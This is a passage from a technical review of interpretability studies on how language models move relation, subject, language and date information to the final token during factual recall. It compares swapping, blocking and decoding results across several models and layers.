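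*Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) tested a broader version of the swap before either study, using 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters and 15 tasks. Most of the tasks ask for something stated in the prompt, such as the city in a short story. In Pythia-2.8b, swaps before layer 13 changed nothing. After swaps at layers 15 and 16, the model answered the donor prompt's question about the receiving prompt's story, as accurately as it normally answers questions. After layer 27, it gave the donor prompt's answer. The middle-layer effect reached at least 70% of the normal probability in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task. It also appeared when the researchers mixed prompts that put the question before the story with prompts that put it after, so what transfers can't depend much on word order.

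Their tasks in Llama 2 70B include factual questions, such as which continent Muhammad Ali lived on. The donor's question had its strongest effect at layer 42, about halfway through the model. Llama 2 70B, rather than Llama-3-8B, is therefore the largest model in which a swap has separated the two stages on factual questions. All the transitions in this model fall within a narrow band of middle layers, so a gap of 30% to 45% of the network's depth doesn't seem typical of large models.

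### Swapping the subject's state instead

A late entity onset might only mean that the model doesn't process the subject until late. To check this, Agarwal compared two swaps on 83 pairs of prompts with the same relation and different subjects. One replaces the state at "is", as before. The other replaces the state at "France" with the state at "Japan".

In the early and middle layers, the subject swap produced "Tokyo" in 90% to 100% of pairs, while the final-token swap did so in about 2.4% (two of 83). In late layers, the subject swap worked in only 2% to 4% of pairs and the final-token swap in 88% to 97%. The switch came at layers 18 to 20 in Llama-3.2-3B, 20 to 22 in Llama-3-8B, 32 in Qwen2.5-3B and 24 to 26 in Phi-2, close to the entity onset in each model. Agarwal concludes that subject information is available early at the subject's position but controls the answer from the final token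 only after the model has moved it there.

Replacing the state at "France" after the first few layers is almost the same as typing "Japan", because the remaining layers then process it as usual. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in Qwen 3 4B, where replacing a single component's output at the words of a request in the first layer recovered 99% of the difference between two requests. The paper treats this as close to replacing the request itself. Agarwal's successful early swaps therefore show only that the state identifies which country the prompt names, not that the model has retrieved anything about that country.

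The two swaps are also largely the same measurement. "The capital of" has identical states in the France and Japan prompts, because no token can use information from later ones. At any layer, the two runs differ only at the country and at "is". We can move the state of "is" from the Japan run into the France run, or the state of "France" from the France run into the Japan run. Either way, the later layers receive the France run's state at the country and the Japan run's state at "is". Variengien and Winsor note that this equivalence holds for final-token swaps in general.

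Suppose this combination yields "Tokyo". The final-token swap into the France prompt then counts as a success, but the subject swap into the Japan prompt counts as a failure because it was meant to yield "Paris". If subjects are single tokens and each pair of prompts is swapped in both directions, the two success rates should add up to roughly 100%, apart from answers that match neither prompt. The reported rates do so at both ends of the network. The crossing curves therefore show one result in two ways. We would expect them to agree with the entity onset, because the final-token half repeats the entity test.

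This comparison keeps the relation the same, so it also can't show whether the state at "Japan" would work equally well in a question about a different relation. In relation-first prompts, that state may already depend on the relation. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested such transfers in small models in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*. For example, they replaced the software name SLIB with JDeveloper in two questions and recorded how the hidden states changed. They then added that change halfway through the network in a third question and compared the effect with actually replacing the name there.

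When the recorded questions asked for a different relation, the transfer's error was 45% lower than that of predicting no change in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 49% lower in Llama-3.2-1B. The transfer mostly reproduced a shift common to both questions, such as a general move towards "Oracle Corporation", JDeveloper's developer, even when the question asked for the programming language. It didn't reliably reproduce the part of the change specific to each relation. The results don't conflict, because Chen and colleagues measured the probabilities of whole answers, while Agarwal counted changed answers. But a swap that reliably changes the answer within one relation may still carry over only partly to another.

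### Steering with directions

Agarwal's last test adds a vector to the final token's state, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. The relation vector is the average difference in state between prompts with the same subject and different relations. The entity vector is the difference in state between two prompts that share a relation. The table shows how often the model then gave the intended answer.

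| Model | Relation, middle layers | Entity, middle layers | Relation, late layers | Entity, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.6% | 6.5% | 61.2% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 16.2% | 58.9% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.0% | 0.9% | 40.7% | 43.0% |
| Phi-2 | 68.2% | 25.3% | 76.4% | 85.9% |

Random directions worked in at most 1.5% of cases. The relation results are useful independent support, because an average over many prompts can't contain the answer for one particular country. The entity results may add very little. If Agarwal built each entity vector from the same two prompts as the test and didn't rescale it, then adding it at full strength gives

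$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{France}} + (\mathbf{x}_{\text{Japan}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{France}}) = \mathbf{x}_{\text{Japan}}$$

and the experiment is the entity swap again. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* notes the same identity for its own steering vectors.

### What an onset layer measures

Entity transfer can be zero at a layer where subject information has already started to reach the final token, because later layers can still attend to "France" after the swap and restore "Paris".

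Because the two swaps are equivalent, an entity swap that succeeds at layer 20 means that the model can attend to "France" in place of "Japan" from layer 21 on and still answer "Tokyo". The entity onset is therefore roughly the layer after which the final token no longer needs information from the subject, and the relation onset is roughly the same point for the relation words. Both onsets mark the end of a transfer. Agarwal's result is that the relation transfer ends first, though the two transfers could begin in the same layer.

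A swap can show an effect several layers after the information arrives. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) studied a version of Llama 3.1 8B that answers either from a passage or from memory. Swapping whole states suggested that the remembered answer enters mainly after layer 18 and is complete after layer 24, but experiments on individual attention components placed most of this transfer in layers 13 to 18. If the lag in Llama-3-8B were also about five layers, subject information would arrive near layer 15, about where relation transfer passes 50%. The relation would also arrive before its own onset, so this doesn't reverse the order, but the onsets are a poor guide to when each transfer begins.

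The abrupt rise in entity transfer doesn't prove that subject information arrives suddenly either, because a swap counts as a transfer only when the donor's answer becomes the model's first choice. Before that, the model's preference for "Paris" over the donor's answer could shrink gradually across many layers.

### Japan or Tokyo

As with the late layers in Mistral, a successful entity swap doesn't show whether the final token's state contains the country or already contains the answer. The conflict test also can't distinguish a state that contains "Japan" from one that already contains "Japanese".

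Some models do appear to move the country itself. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that attention heads in GPT-2 small copy a country's name to the final token, and that a later MLP pushes the state towards the capital. They report the same mechanism in models up to Llama-2 7B. One of the heads can also turn some countries into their capitals alone, so the two possibilities can coexist in one model.

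Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, saw the same sequence with the logit lens. In one GPT-2 Medium example, the top word at the final token was "Poland" at layer 18, and the MLP in layer 19 changed it to "Warsaw". They then inserted such MLP outputs into meaningless prompts that only repeated a country's name. The correct capital became the top word in 21.3% of cases, which is evidence for a reusable but not very dependable "capital of" step. The procedure worked in only 7.8% of cases for past tenses, another of Agarwal's families.

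Agarwal's steering results suggest that information about the country may remain available late in the network. In Llama-3-8B, steering with the average relation vector in late layers still produced the intended answer in 58.9% of cases. If the final token's state for "The capital of France is" contained only "Paris" by then, a general shift from capitals to languages shouldn't be enough to produce "French". The state may still contain "France", or the last layers may attend to that word again.

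Even with a better test, the question would be hard to settle using only these layers. Lv and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the country's name becomes noticeable at layer 9 and the capital overtakes it at layer 10, so an experiment that skips every other layer could easily miss the change from one to the other.

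## Llama-3.2-3B measured by blocking, swapping and decoding

In Llama-3.2-3B, Agarwal's swaps put the relation onset at layer 6 and the entity onset at layer 18. *Paths Not Taken* reports blocking and logit-lens results for the same 28-layer model, and neither shows a gap that large. The difference must therefore come from the measurements or the prompts.

### One marked word in place of six

*Paths Not Taken* uses 477 facts, each written as a prompt in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, for a total of 2,862 prompts. The facts cover ten relations, such as a country's currency, an object's colour and the instrument a musician plays. OpenAI's o1 model drafted the facts and translations, and the researchers checked them by hand.

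They also chose the words that carry each relation by hand. In "The official currency of Brazil is called the", they marked only "currency". Under Geva and colleagues' rule, "The", "official", "currency", "of", "is" and "called" would all count as relation words. Some prompts have two or three marked words, such as "college" and "attended" in "The college that Haruki Murakami attended was called".

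Blocking only "currency" avoids the first-position bias, because the final token can still attend to the first token, and it doesn't remove words that matter mainly for grammar. But "is" and "called" come after "currency" and can attend to it, so they can pass the relation on to the final "the". The broader rule prevents this by also blocking the final token from attending to "is" and "called". If blocking "currency" does little damage in some layers, the relation may still be reaching the final token there through these later words.

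### Damage in the same layers

The block covered six layers at a time, about a fifth of the model, centred on each layer in turn. In layers 10 to 20, blocking either the subject or the marked relation words significantly lowered the probability of the model's prediction. The pattern was very similar in English and in the other languages. *Paths Not Taken* gives this range for both blocks and doesn't report whether one drop peaks before the other.

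This result doesn't rule out relation and subject information arriving one after the other, since a relation peak at layer 12 and a subject peak at layer 18 would both fall inside the range. It is harder to reconcile with GPT-2's large relation drop in the very early layers, because a six-layer block centred on layer 10 covers roughly layers 7 to 12.

Averaging may have widened both drops. The researchers found that the attention heads that matter most for a book's original language differ from those that matter most for classifying animals. If these heads are in different layers, the subject curve averaged over all ten relations will be broad even if each relation has a narrow peak. The English prompts also mix word orders. Five of the ten templates put the marked words before the subject, two put them after it (as in "Banana has a color of"), and three have them on both sides. In the GPT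 models, word order changed the relation curve much more than the subject curve.

Wrong answers may also obscure the order in which relation and subject information arrive. Llama-3.2-3B answered about 61% of the English test prompts correctly. Geva and colleagues filtered for correct answers, but the description of the Llama blocking experiment doesn't mention such a filter. Saynova and colleagues found a much less clear order in GPT-2 XL when the model was guessing.

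### From "religion" to "Buddhism"

The decoding experiment tests whether the relation itself appears at the final token. For "The official religion in Thailand is", the researchers expected the logit lens to show "religion" as the top word in the middle layers and "Buddhism" later. They counted a prompt if the top word was the English relation word or a close equivalent. To find equivalents, they used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to discard unrelated words, then had GPT-4o score the rest from 0 to 1. Words that scored above 0.8 were accepted, so "hue" could count for "color".

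At layer 16, the relation word was on top in 43.30% of the English prompts and 32.65% of the non-English prompts. Both figures probably understate how often the relation is present. The model answers more than 43% of the English prompts correctly, which would be difficult without information about what the prompt asks for. The scoring also excludes members of a category. GPT-4o's instructions give "yen" a score below 0.5 as a match for "currency", so the Brazil prompt would count as a failure if its top word were "yen". But a state that contained "currency" and nothing about Brazil might produce that word. The non-English figure may be further understated because the test looks for an English word, so a state with the Japanese word for "religion" on top would presumably not count.

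The share of prompts where the correct English answer ranks first starts to rise at layer 15 and peaks at layer 21. Only one word can rank first, so the answer displaces the relation word. The state may still contain the relation after that.

The researchers also applied the lens to the attention updates alone, as Geva and colleagues had done, but counted only the first layer whose update had the model's prediction as its top word. They wanted to avoid counting components that merely pass on an already extracted answer. In English, extraction most often starts with the attention update at layer 15. Later layers may contribute more than the curve suggests, because repeat extractions aren't counted.

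Layer 15 may not be specific to factual recall. When the model was asked to translate an English word, that word appeared at the final token by about layers 15 to 17. The word was in the prompt, so the model didn't have to recall a fact to find it. This model may move content to the final token in its middle layers, whatever the task.

Decoding finds the answer at layer 15 in a single update and the relation at layer 16 in the whole hidden state. Because these are different vectors, the layers don't show that the answer arrives before the relation, which would reverse the usual order. An update can have "Buddhism" as its top word while the hidden state it is added to still has "religion" on top.

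### The measurements side by side

The blocking and decoding rows below come from *Paths Not Taken* and the swapping rows from Agarwal.

| Measurement in Llama-3.2-3B | Relation | Subject or answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking: layers with significant damage | 10–20 | 10–20 |
| Decoding attention updates: strongest layer for extraction in English | Not measured | About 15 |
| Decoding the whole state | Relation word on top in 43.30% of English prompts at 16 | Correct English answer most often on top at 21 |
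| Swapping: onset at a threshold of 0.4 | 6 | 18 |
| Swapping: onset at a threshold of 0.5 | 14 | 18 |

Each method seems to detect a later point in the same transfer of subject information to the final token. The final token depends on the subject from about layer 10, and attention most often starts to output the answer around layer 15. By layer 18, a swapped state often determines the answer. The answer is most often the top word at layer 21. The decoding results also show a sign of the early part of this transfer. In Japanese prompts that the model answered correctly, the average rank of the English answer began to improve around layer 10, long before it reached the top.

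The swapping and decoding results for the relation are harder to reconcile. A swap at layer 6 changes which property the model names in more than 40% of cases, ten layers before the relation shows up in decoding. Huang and Chang's vision model showed the opposite order, with a classifier able to decode the count well before the state controlled the answer. The difference is plausible because "religion" is a strange continuation of "The official religion in Thailand is", and a state could lead later layers to name a religion even if decoding never ranks "religion" first. A classifier trained to recognise the relation might find it much earlier.

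Early relation information could be sufficient for many prompts but necessary for very few, which would explain why the blocking and swapping results also seem inconsistent. The relation may be able to control the answer from layer 6, yet blocking it in only the first few layers seems to have little effect. If we block "currency" in layers 1 to 6, the final token can still attend to it in layer 10.

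The damage from blocking the relation in later layers is more surprising, because by layer 14 the donor's relation usually prevails in Agarwal's conflict test. Attention to "currency" at layer 18 may just increase the model's confidence in an answer it would have given anyway. That effect would show up in blocking results but not in swapping results.

Differences between the prompts could also explain the twelve-layer gap. The official language of a country is the only relation that appears in both studies, and the swap prompts always put the relation first, so the swap results might look different for currencies or musicians. A direct comparison would run all three methods on the official-language prompts. The sample is small, with 33 prompts in Agarwal and 45 English ones in *Paths Not Taken*, but it would show whether the gap remains on prompts where blocking gives overlapping ranges.

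### Why the very early drop is missing

GPT-J also has 28 layers, and Geva and colleagues blocked five of them at a time, almost the same window width as in the Llama-3.2-3B test. They found the largest relation drop in the early layers. Differences in depth or window width can't explain why Llama-3.2-3B doesn't show the same pattern, but the choice of relation words or the model family could.

The choice of which words to block probably explains part of it. In GPT-J, leaving the first token unblocked removed most of the relation effect in layers 5 to 20. An earlier peak remained, but some of it could come from ordinary grammar. In the first layers, the final token presumably has to pick up its immediate context, such as "the" following "is called". Blocking all non-subject words removes that context, while blocking "currency" leaves it intact. Saynova and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL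 fit this explanation, because blocking non-subject words did a lot of damage even in ordinary text.

The evidence for a difference between model families is weaker. It is unclear from Endy and colleagues' account of Llama 3 whether the early drop was absent. If it was absent, and they used the broad definition of relation, marking fewer words couldn't be the whole explanation. But if their relation block included the first token, it would add damage in the final layers and could make an early drop less noticeable.

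To separate the two explanations, we could run both definitions of relation in both models. The prompts should be the same English ones, restricted to facts that both models know, with the same window width and the first token always open. Suppose that GPT-J still shows an early drop when we block all the other non-subject words, and that Llama-3.2-3B still shows none when we block only the marked words. The two new combinations would then be informative:

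| GPT-J, marked words only | Llama-3.2-3B, all non-subject words | What removes the early drop |
|---|---|---|
| No early drop | Early drop | Marking fewer words |
| Early drop | No early drop | Changing the model |
| No early drop | No early drop | Either change by itself |
| Early drop | Early drop | Only both changes together |

If GPT-J loses its early drop as soon as the first token is open or the prompts change, neither explanation is needed.

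Two more blocks would help interpret these results. Blocking only the unmarked words, such as "of", "is" and "called", would measure how much early damage comes from losing the grammatical context. Blocking "currency" from those later words as well as from the final token would stop them from passing the relation on. If an early drop appeared in Llama-3.2-3B only with this second block, the final token would be getting the relation early through the neighbouring words.

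## Multilingual prompts and prompts with a date

Words such as "of" and "called" contribute little to the relation, but they indicate which language a prompt is in. A multilingual model needs that information to complete "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is") with the Spanish "Berlín" rather than "Berlin". A date can also change the answer, although it is part of neither the subject nor the relation. For example, "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has one answer in 2010 and another in 2020. If the final token needs this extra information, it may keep attending to non-subject words after it already has the relation.

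### Three multilingual models under the block

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Models Remember?*, tested recall in English and ten other languages using XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and mT5-xl (3.7 billion). The published version, *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2025), added EuroLLM (9 billion).

XGLM and EuroLLM are decoder-only models, like GPT-2. mT5 has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the whole prompt, with a marker in place of the missing answer, and lets every token attend to every other token. The decoder then generates the missing words, and each of its 24 layers uses cross-attention to attend to the encoder's output. For mT5, the final token is therefore the last token in the decoder's input, and the layer numbers below refer to decoder layers.

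The researchers kept only prompts that the model answers correctly. XGLM and EuroLLM need the answer to come last, which is awkward in languages that put the verb at the end, such as Japanese and Korean. XGLM was left with 1,812 prompts in English but only 116 in Korean and 6 in Japanese. mT5, which can fill a gap anywhere in a sentence, had 630 in Korean and 358 in Japanese. The main XGLM analysis leaves out Japanese, Hebrew and Persian.

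To match Geva and colleagues, the study blocked the final token's attention in about 18% of the layers at a time, or six layers in XGLM, seven in EuroLLM and four in mT5. Blocking attention to the subject harmed predictions most in the later layers of all three models (around layer 25 of 32 in XGLM), as in the GPT experiments.

The non-subject words follow the GPT order less closely. In XGLM, blocking them lowered the answer's probability by about 80% in the early and middle layers, and by nearly 100% in layers 5 to 10 for some languages. The effect then weakened but continued to the last layers, and in Arabic and Korean it stayed strong to the end. In EuroLLM and mT5, the effect peaked in the early layers and again in the late ones. The final token depends on non-subject words early in these models, but that dependence doesn't end before the subject becomes important.

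GPT-2 XL's subject peak plausibly comes late because the model enriches the subject's state slowly. That can't explain mT5's late subject peak, because mT5's decoder attends to the same finished subject states in every layer.

### France and Germany in two languages

Fierro and colleagues also swapped the final token's state between prompts, one layer at a time. They used three designs, each comparing two pieces of information. The table shows which answer to expect if only one of the two has reached the final token.

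| Comparison | Donor prompt | Receiving prompt | Only the first has arrived | Only the second has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation and subject | "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | "Berlin" | "French" |
| Language and answer | "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" | "Berlin" | "París" |
| Relation and language | "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" | "París" | "French" |

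The first design pairs prompts within one language, in the same way as Agarwal's conflict test, and gave the same two stages, first "Berlin" and then the donor's own answer, "Paris". In English, the answer changed at about the layers where extraction events peak. This design also counts "French", the kind of answer that Agarwal's test left out.

The second design keeps the relation the same and changes the subject and the language. An unaffected model answers "Berlín". If the donor's state has set the output language to English but hasn't yet determined the city, the model answers "Berlin". If the state contains the city but no language, the model should answer "París". The researchers counted an answer only if its spelling identified the language, so "Asia", which is spelled the same in English and Spanish, didn't count.

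The third design keeps the subject and changes the relation and the language. The Spanish prompt asks for France's official language, so an unaffected model answers "francés". A donor state that contains "capital of" but no output language should change the answer to "París", while one that contains only the output language should change it to "French".

These are the results of the second and third designs. Each cell gives the lowest and highest share of prompt pairs across the receiving languages.

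| Design and outcome | XGLM | EuroLLM | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second: language without the answer ("Berlin") | 3–51% | 12–76% | 20–38% |
| Second: answer without the language ("París") | 0–9% | 0–7% | 0–1% |
| Third: relation without the language ("París") | 9–65% | 4–71% | 0–6% |
| Third: language without the relation ("French") | 2–22% | 1–9% | 8–26% |

The EuroLLM figures for the third design leave out Hebrew and Japanese, which had only 20 pairs between them and produced neither outcome.

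In the second design, the output language nearly always transfers before the answer in all three models. In the third, the relation usually transfers before the output language in the two decoder-only models, XGLM and EuroLLM. The exceptions are Ukrainian in XGLM, where each outcome occurred six times, and Vietnamese in EuroLLM, where "French"-type answers outnumbered "París"-type answers by eight to four, but both are based on very few cases. Together with the first design, these results indicate that the final token in XGLM and EuroLLM receives the relation first, then the output language, then the answer.

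The "París" answers in the third design most likely come from the relation. Since both prompts are about France, these answers could also arise if the state already contained the idea of Paris in no particular language. But such a state would also produce "París" in the second design, where that answer was rare.

mT5 works differently. The relation takes effect at the final token in about layers 15 to 21 and the language in about layers 15 to 19, and neither often appears without the other when both differ. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the two arrive at about the same time. In all ten languages, however, the language appeared without the relation more often than the reverse, so if there is an order in mT5, the language may be slightly ahead. They suggest that mT5 has no reason to learn separate stages, because the encoder's states are the same at every decoder layer. In a decoder-only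 model, the earlier tokens keep changing, so it can pay to attend to each of them when it is most useful.

The relation seems to be largely independent of language. When an English prompt and a prompt in another language shared a relation, replacing the second prompt's final-token state with the English one in the middle layers of a decoder-only model barely reduced the probability of answers such as "Berlín", and raised it for some languages. The model can therefore use an English "capital of" in a Spanish sentence, sometimes more effectively than the relation it built from the Spanish words. *Paths Not Taken* found that disabling the five attention heads that matter most for a relation in English also sharply lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on non-English prompts it had previously answered correctly.

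### English is an unusual donor

The donor prompt was in English in every cross-language swap, and English may be the easiest language to switch to. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took the final token's state from a translation the model does well and put it into one it does badly. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, states from translations into English switched the output to English starting around layers 15 and 16. An average of many such states worked just as well, so at that depth the donor supplied only the output language. From layer 17, a donor translating the same sentence did better than one translating a different sentence. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order, language before content, again one layer apart.

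Switching between similar languages was much harder. Swapping a Swedish translation into a Norwegian Nynorsk one produced Swedish in at most 12% of cases, and the switch came at about layer 24. For Russian in place of Ukrainian, the maximum was 8%. If other languages behave like this in XGLM and EuroLLM, the language stage measured with English donors is partly a switch to the model's default language, and a Spanish donor in a Turkish prompt might take effect later or hardly at all.

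In both translation and factual recall, the final token seems to receive the instruction before the content. The instruction is "into Italian" in a translation prompt and "capital of" in a factual prompt. In Dumas and colleagues' experiments with single-word translation, the output language was settled before the word. They describe the order in factual recall as the opposite of theirs, but that is true only if we compare the word being translated with the relation. If we compare it with the answer, the two studies agree, because "Berlin"-type answers in the second design also show the language arriving before the content.

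*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) splits the instruction further, into word order and language. The prompts asked for translations between languages with different word orders, such as French, which puts "car" before "green", and Dutch, which does the reverse. The researchers put states from a prompt about a red chair in Dutch into a prompt about a green car in French. In Llama 3 8B, swaps from layer 14 gave "verte" (the French for "green", in the Dutch position), swaps from layer 17 gave the Dutch "groene", and swaps from layer 19 gave "rode", the donor's own answer. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, word order changed first, then language, then content. In the ninth, Llama 3 switched word order and language at the same layer. The effect of word order alone was generally modest, and negligible in one of the three models, so the evidence for this stage is weaker than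 for the other two.

### How the relation can be settled while non-subject words still matter

The knockout and swapping results for the decoder-only models look inconsistent. The swaps suggest that the relation has reached the final token by the middle layers, yet blocking the non-subject words still hurts predictions in the late layers, particularly in EuroLLM.

Both can be true because the block treats "La", "capital" and "de" as one group, and these words can carry the output language as well as the relation. Suppose the final token has the relation by layer 12 and takes the output language from the same words in layers 18 to 22. Blocking the group would do damage in both ranges, while a swap at layer 13 would transfer only the relation. In the swap experiments, the language arrives just before extraction begins, so this account roughly predicts a late non-subject peak close to the subject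 peak.

The failed swaps between similar languages are also consistent with this. Replacing the final token's state at layer 24 doesn't turn Nynorsk into Swedish, possibly because later layers take the exact language from words in the prompt, which the swap doesn't change. Qian and Scherrer say that other positions may carry the signal.

Still, the late peak could have a different cause. The non-subject group often includes the first token, and the first-position bias that Endy and colleagues found in transformers was strongest in the final layers. That bias could produce a late peak unrelated to language. Losing the grammatical context could also contribute.

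To help decide between these explanations, we could block the non-subject words in the late layers only and see which wrong answers the model outputs in place of "Berlín". "Berlin" would mean that it had lost the information about which language to use, and "alemán" ("German") that it had lost the relation. An unrelated word would suggest general disruption. If the language explanation is right, English prompts should also show a weaker late peak, because a model that defaults to English depends less on information about the prompt's language.

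mT5 needs a slightly different explanation. Blocking the non-subject words hurts it in the early decoder layers, but swapped states don't change the relation until about layer 15. The decoder may simply take in the relation over many layers, in which case an early swap fails because later layers can still attend to the receiving prompt. Or the early layers may mostly use these words to work out which gap to fill. Fierro and colleagues suspect something like this about the final token's attention to itself, which also matters in mT5 but hardly at all in XGLM.

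### Where a date enters

Prompts with a date offer a cleaner case, because an experimenter can block the date without blocking the relation. Niwa and colleagues used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. Each prompt gave the date, then the subject, then the relation, and followed five completed examples. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model. They kept only facts whose answer changes between 2010 and 2020, and only if the model gave at least two different correct answers for different years.

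They stopped different parts of the prompt from attending to "2010", in windows of nine layers:

| Tokens that can't attend to the date | Where the answer's probability falls |
|---|---|
| Subject ("Cristiano Ronaldo") | Early to middle layers |
| Final token ("for") | From the middle layers onward |
| Other relation words ("played") | A shallow dip in the middle layers |

The order was the same in all four models. The date thus reaches the final token by two routes. The subject tokens take in the date early, and the final token later receives it along with the subject information. The final token also attends to the date directly.

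To measure the two routes, the researchers blocked attention to the date in every layer for all later positions except the ones they chose. For each condition, they took the score of the right answer minus the score of another year's answer, and subtracted the same difference when no position could attend to the date. If $G$ is this gain, with $S$ for the subject route and $L$ for the direct one, then independent routes should give

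$$G_S + G_L = G_{\text{both}}$$

The sum was within 5% of the combined gain in three models and 7% below it in the DeepSeek model. With both routes open, the models kept 69% to 90% of the date's normal effect, so the remaining 10% to 31% depends on some other position attending to the date. Weakening the subject route also didn't strengthen the direct route, which is reassuring because in the vision-language results, blocking one path made the model use another.

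The subject route's share of the combined gain depends on the relation. It was 64% to 75% for political offices but only 20% to 46% for sports teams, a difference that an average over relations would hide.

The subject route carries information specific to Ronaldo in a given year, not just the year itself. When the researchers replaced the state at "Ronaldo" in a 2020 prompt with the one from a 2010 prompt, the score of "Real Madrid" rose and that of "Juventus" fell, while other years' answers hardly changed. A general shift from 2020 to 2010, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The date has therefore combined with the subject by the middle layers, and the relation can't have influenced this because "played for" comes later in the sentence.

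In the earlier paper *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found attention heads in the middle layers of three models that matter for dated facts but not for timeless ones. Disabling two of them, in layers 15 and 18 of Llama 2 7B, lowered the average probability of the right dated answer from 29.7% to 25.6% and left timeless facts almost unchanged. The heads attend to both the year and the subject, so they could belong to either route, and the small drop suggests that they account for only part of how the model recalls dated facts.

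In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler prompt with no subject, "In 1960 there", where the model chooses between "was" and "will". In OLMo2-7B, they could change the tense by altering a single direction in the state at the year's last token, at any layer from 4 to 22. A change at layer 22 can affect the next word only if later layers still take information from that token. This agrees with the late direct route, although choosing a tense is much easier than recalling a football club.

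### What the date says about the relation

Niwa and colleagues never blocked the final token's attention to "played" or to "Ronaldo", so their study doesn't show whether relation or subject information arrives first. It does affect how we should interpret a late non-subject peak. Geva and colleagues' rule would count "2010" as part of the relation. Knocking out attention to all the non-subject words would then cause damage from the middle layers onward, even if the information from "played" had reached the final token much earlier. The output language could have the same effect in EuroLLM, where no one has blocked the language cues separately.

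Niwa and colleagues also found that changing the relation from "played for" to "was attending" had a much larger effect than changing the year on which heads attended from the final token to the subject, "Ronaldo". This was true in every layer of every model. They then removed what the 10% of heads most sensitive to the relation took from the subject's last token. This changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% when they did the same to similar heads chosen at random.

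The replacement also changes the final token, from "for" to "attending", so the two runs differ at that position before the first layer, whether or not anything has arrived from "played". Therefore, "in every layer" does not show that the relation arrives at the very start. A prompt such as "In 2010, the club of Cristiano Ronaldo was" would avoid this problem, because its last word is the same for any relation. Blocking "2010", "club" and "Cristiano Ronaldo" separately in that prompt would show when the final token depends on each one.

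## Whether extraction depends on the relation arriving first

The relation may arrive first in GPT models because attention can pick out "Paris" at "France" only once the final token's state contains "capital of". Alternatively, the relation and the subject could contribute separately, and the order would only reflect which layers handle each. Geva and colleagues favour the first explanation, while *Summing Up the Facts* argues that models mostly rely on separate contributions.

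### The relation as a query

Leaving out a normalisation step, the product of the final token's query and the key at position $c$ in layer $\ell$ gives the score

$$s_c^{\ell} = \frac{\left(\mathbf{x}_N^{\ell-1} W_Q\right)\left(\mathbf{x}_c^{\ell-1} W_K\right)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d/H}}$$

Suppose the final token's state is the sum of a relation part $\mathbf{r}$ and everything else. The relation part then adds $(\mathbf{r}W_Q)(\mathbf{x}_c^{\ell-1}W_K)^{\top}/\sqrt{d/H}$ to the attention score for position $c$. If this raises the score of "France" by 2 and doesn't change the other positions' scores, the softmax weight on "France" rises from 0.20 to 0.65.

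The final token's query in layer $\ell$ comes from its state after layer $\ell-1$, so relation information that arrives during layer 30 cannot affect that layer's queries. A head that needs the relation to attend to the subject must therefore be in a later layer than those that bring in the relation information, unless the last word of the prompt already supplies enough of that information.

The query affects only the weight $A_{Nc}$ in the head's output from position $c$, which is $A_{Nc}\,\mathbf{x}_c^{\ell-1}W_VW_O$. In "Beats Music is owned by", the mask keeps "owned" out of the state at "Music", so each head has the same vector to copy from there whatever relation follows. The relation can change how much of that vector a head copies, but it can't make a head that copies a company's country copy its owner. To select "Apple" in this way, the relation has to raise the weight on "Music"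 in heads that copy owners, or lower it in the others. Changing the question should therefore visibly change how much these heads attend to the subject.

The prediction is weaker for "The capital of France is" because the state at "France" can already contain the relation. A head could then copy "Paris" from that state even if the query contains no information about the relation.

### Adding up separate contributions

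On the additive account, some components raise the scores of words associated with France, others raise the scores of capitals in general, and "Paris" wins because it gets both. The scores in this example are invented:

| Word | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| French | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Europe | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| London | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 2 | 2 |

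If these were the only words, the softmax of the summed scores would give "Paris" 78%. With the subject scores alone, "Paris" would tie with "French" at about 41%, and with the relation scores alone, it would tie with "London" and "Tokyo" at about 31%. The order of addition doesn't change the sum, so on this account the relation doesn't have to arrive first, as long as both contributions are there by the last layer.

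The evidence comes mainly from Pythia-2.8b, a model with 32 layers, on 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". In every prompt the subject comes before the relation. The researchers measured how much each head directly adds to the answer's score, and split that amount by the position it comes from:

$$D_c = \left(A_{Nc}\,\mathbf{x}_c^{\ell-1} W_V W_O\right)\cdot \mathbf{e}_o$$

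Here $\mathbf{e}_o$ is the row of the output matrix for the answer, and the formula omits a final rescaling. They called a head a subject head if its contribution from the subject tokens was, on average, more than ten times its contribution from the relation tokens, and a relation head if its contribution from the relation tokens was more than ten times that from the subject tokens. They called the rest mixed heads.

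| Component | Layers of the top three heads | Share of the answer's final score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 17, 17, 21 | 18% |
| Relation heads | 13, 14, 18 | 24% |
| Mixed heads | 22, 23, 26 | 27% |
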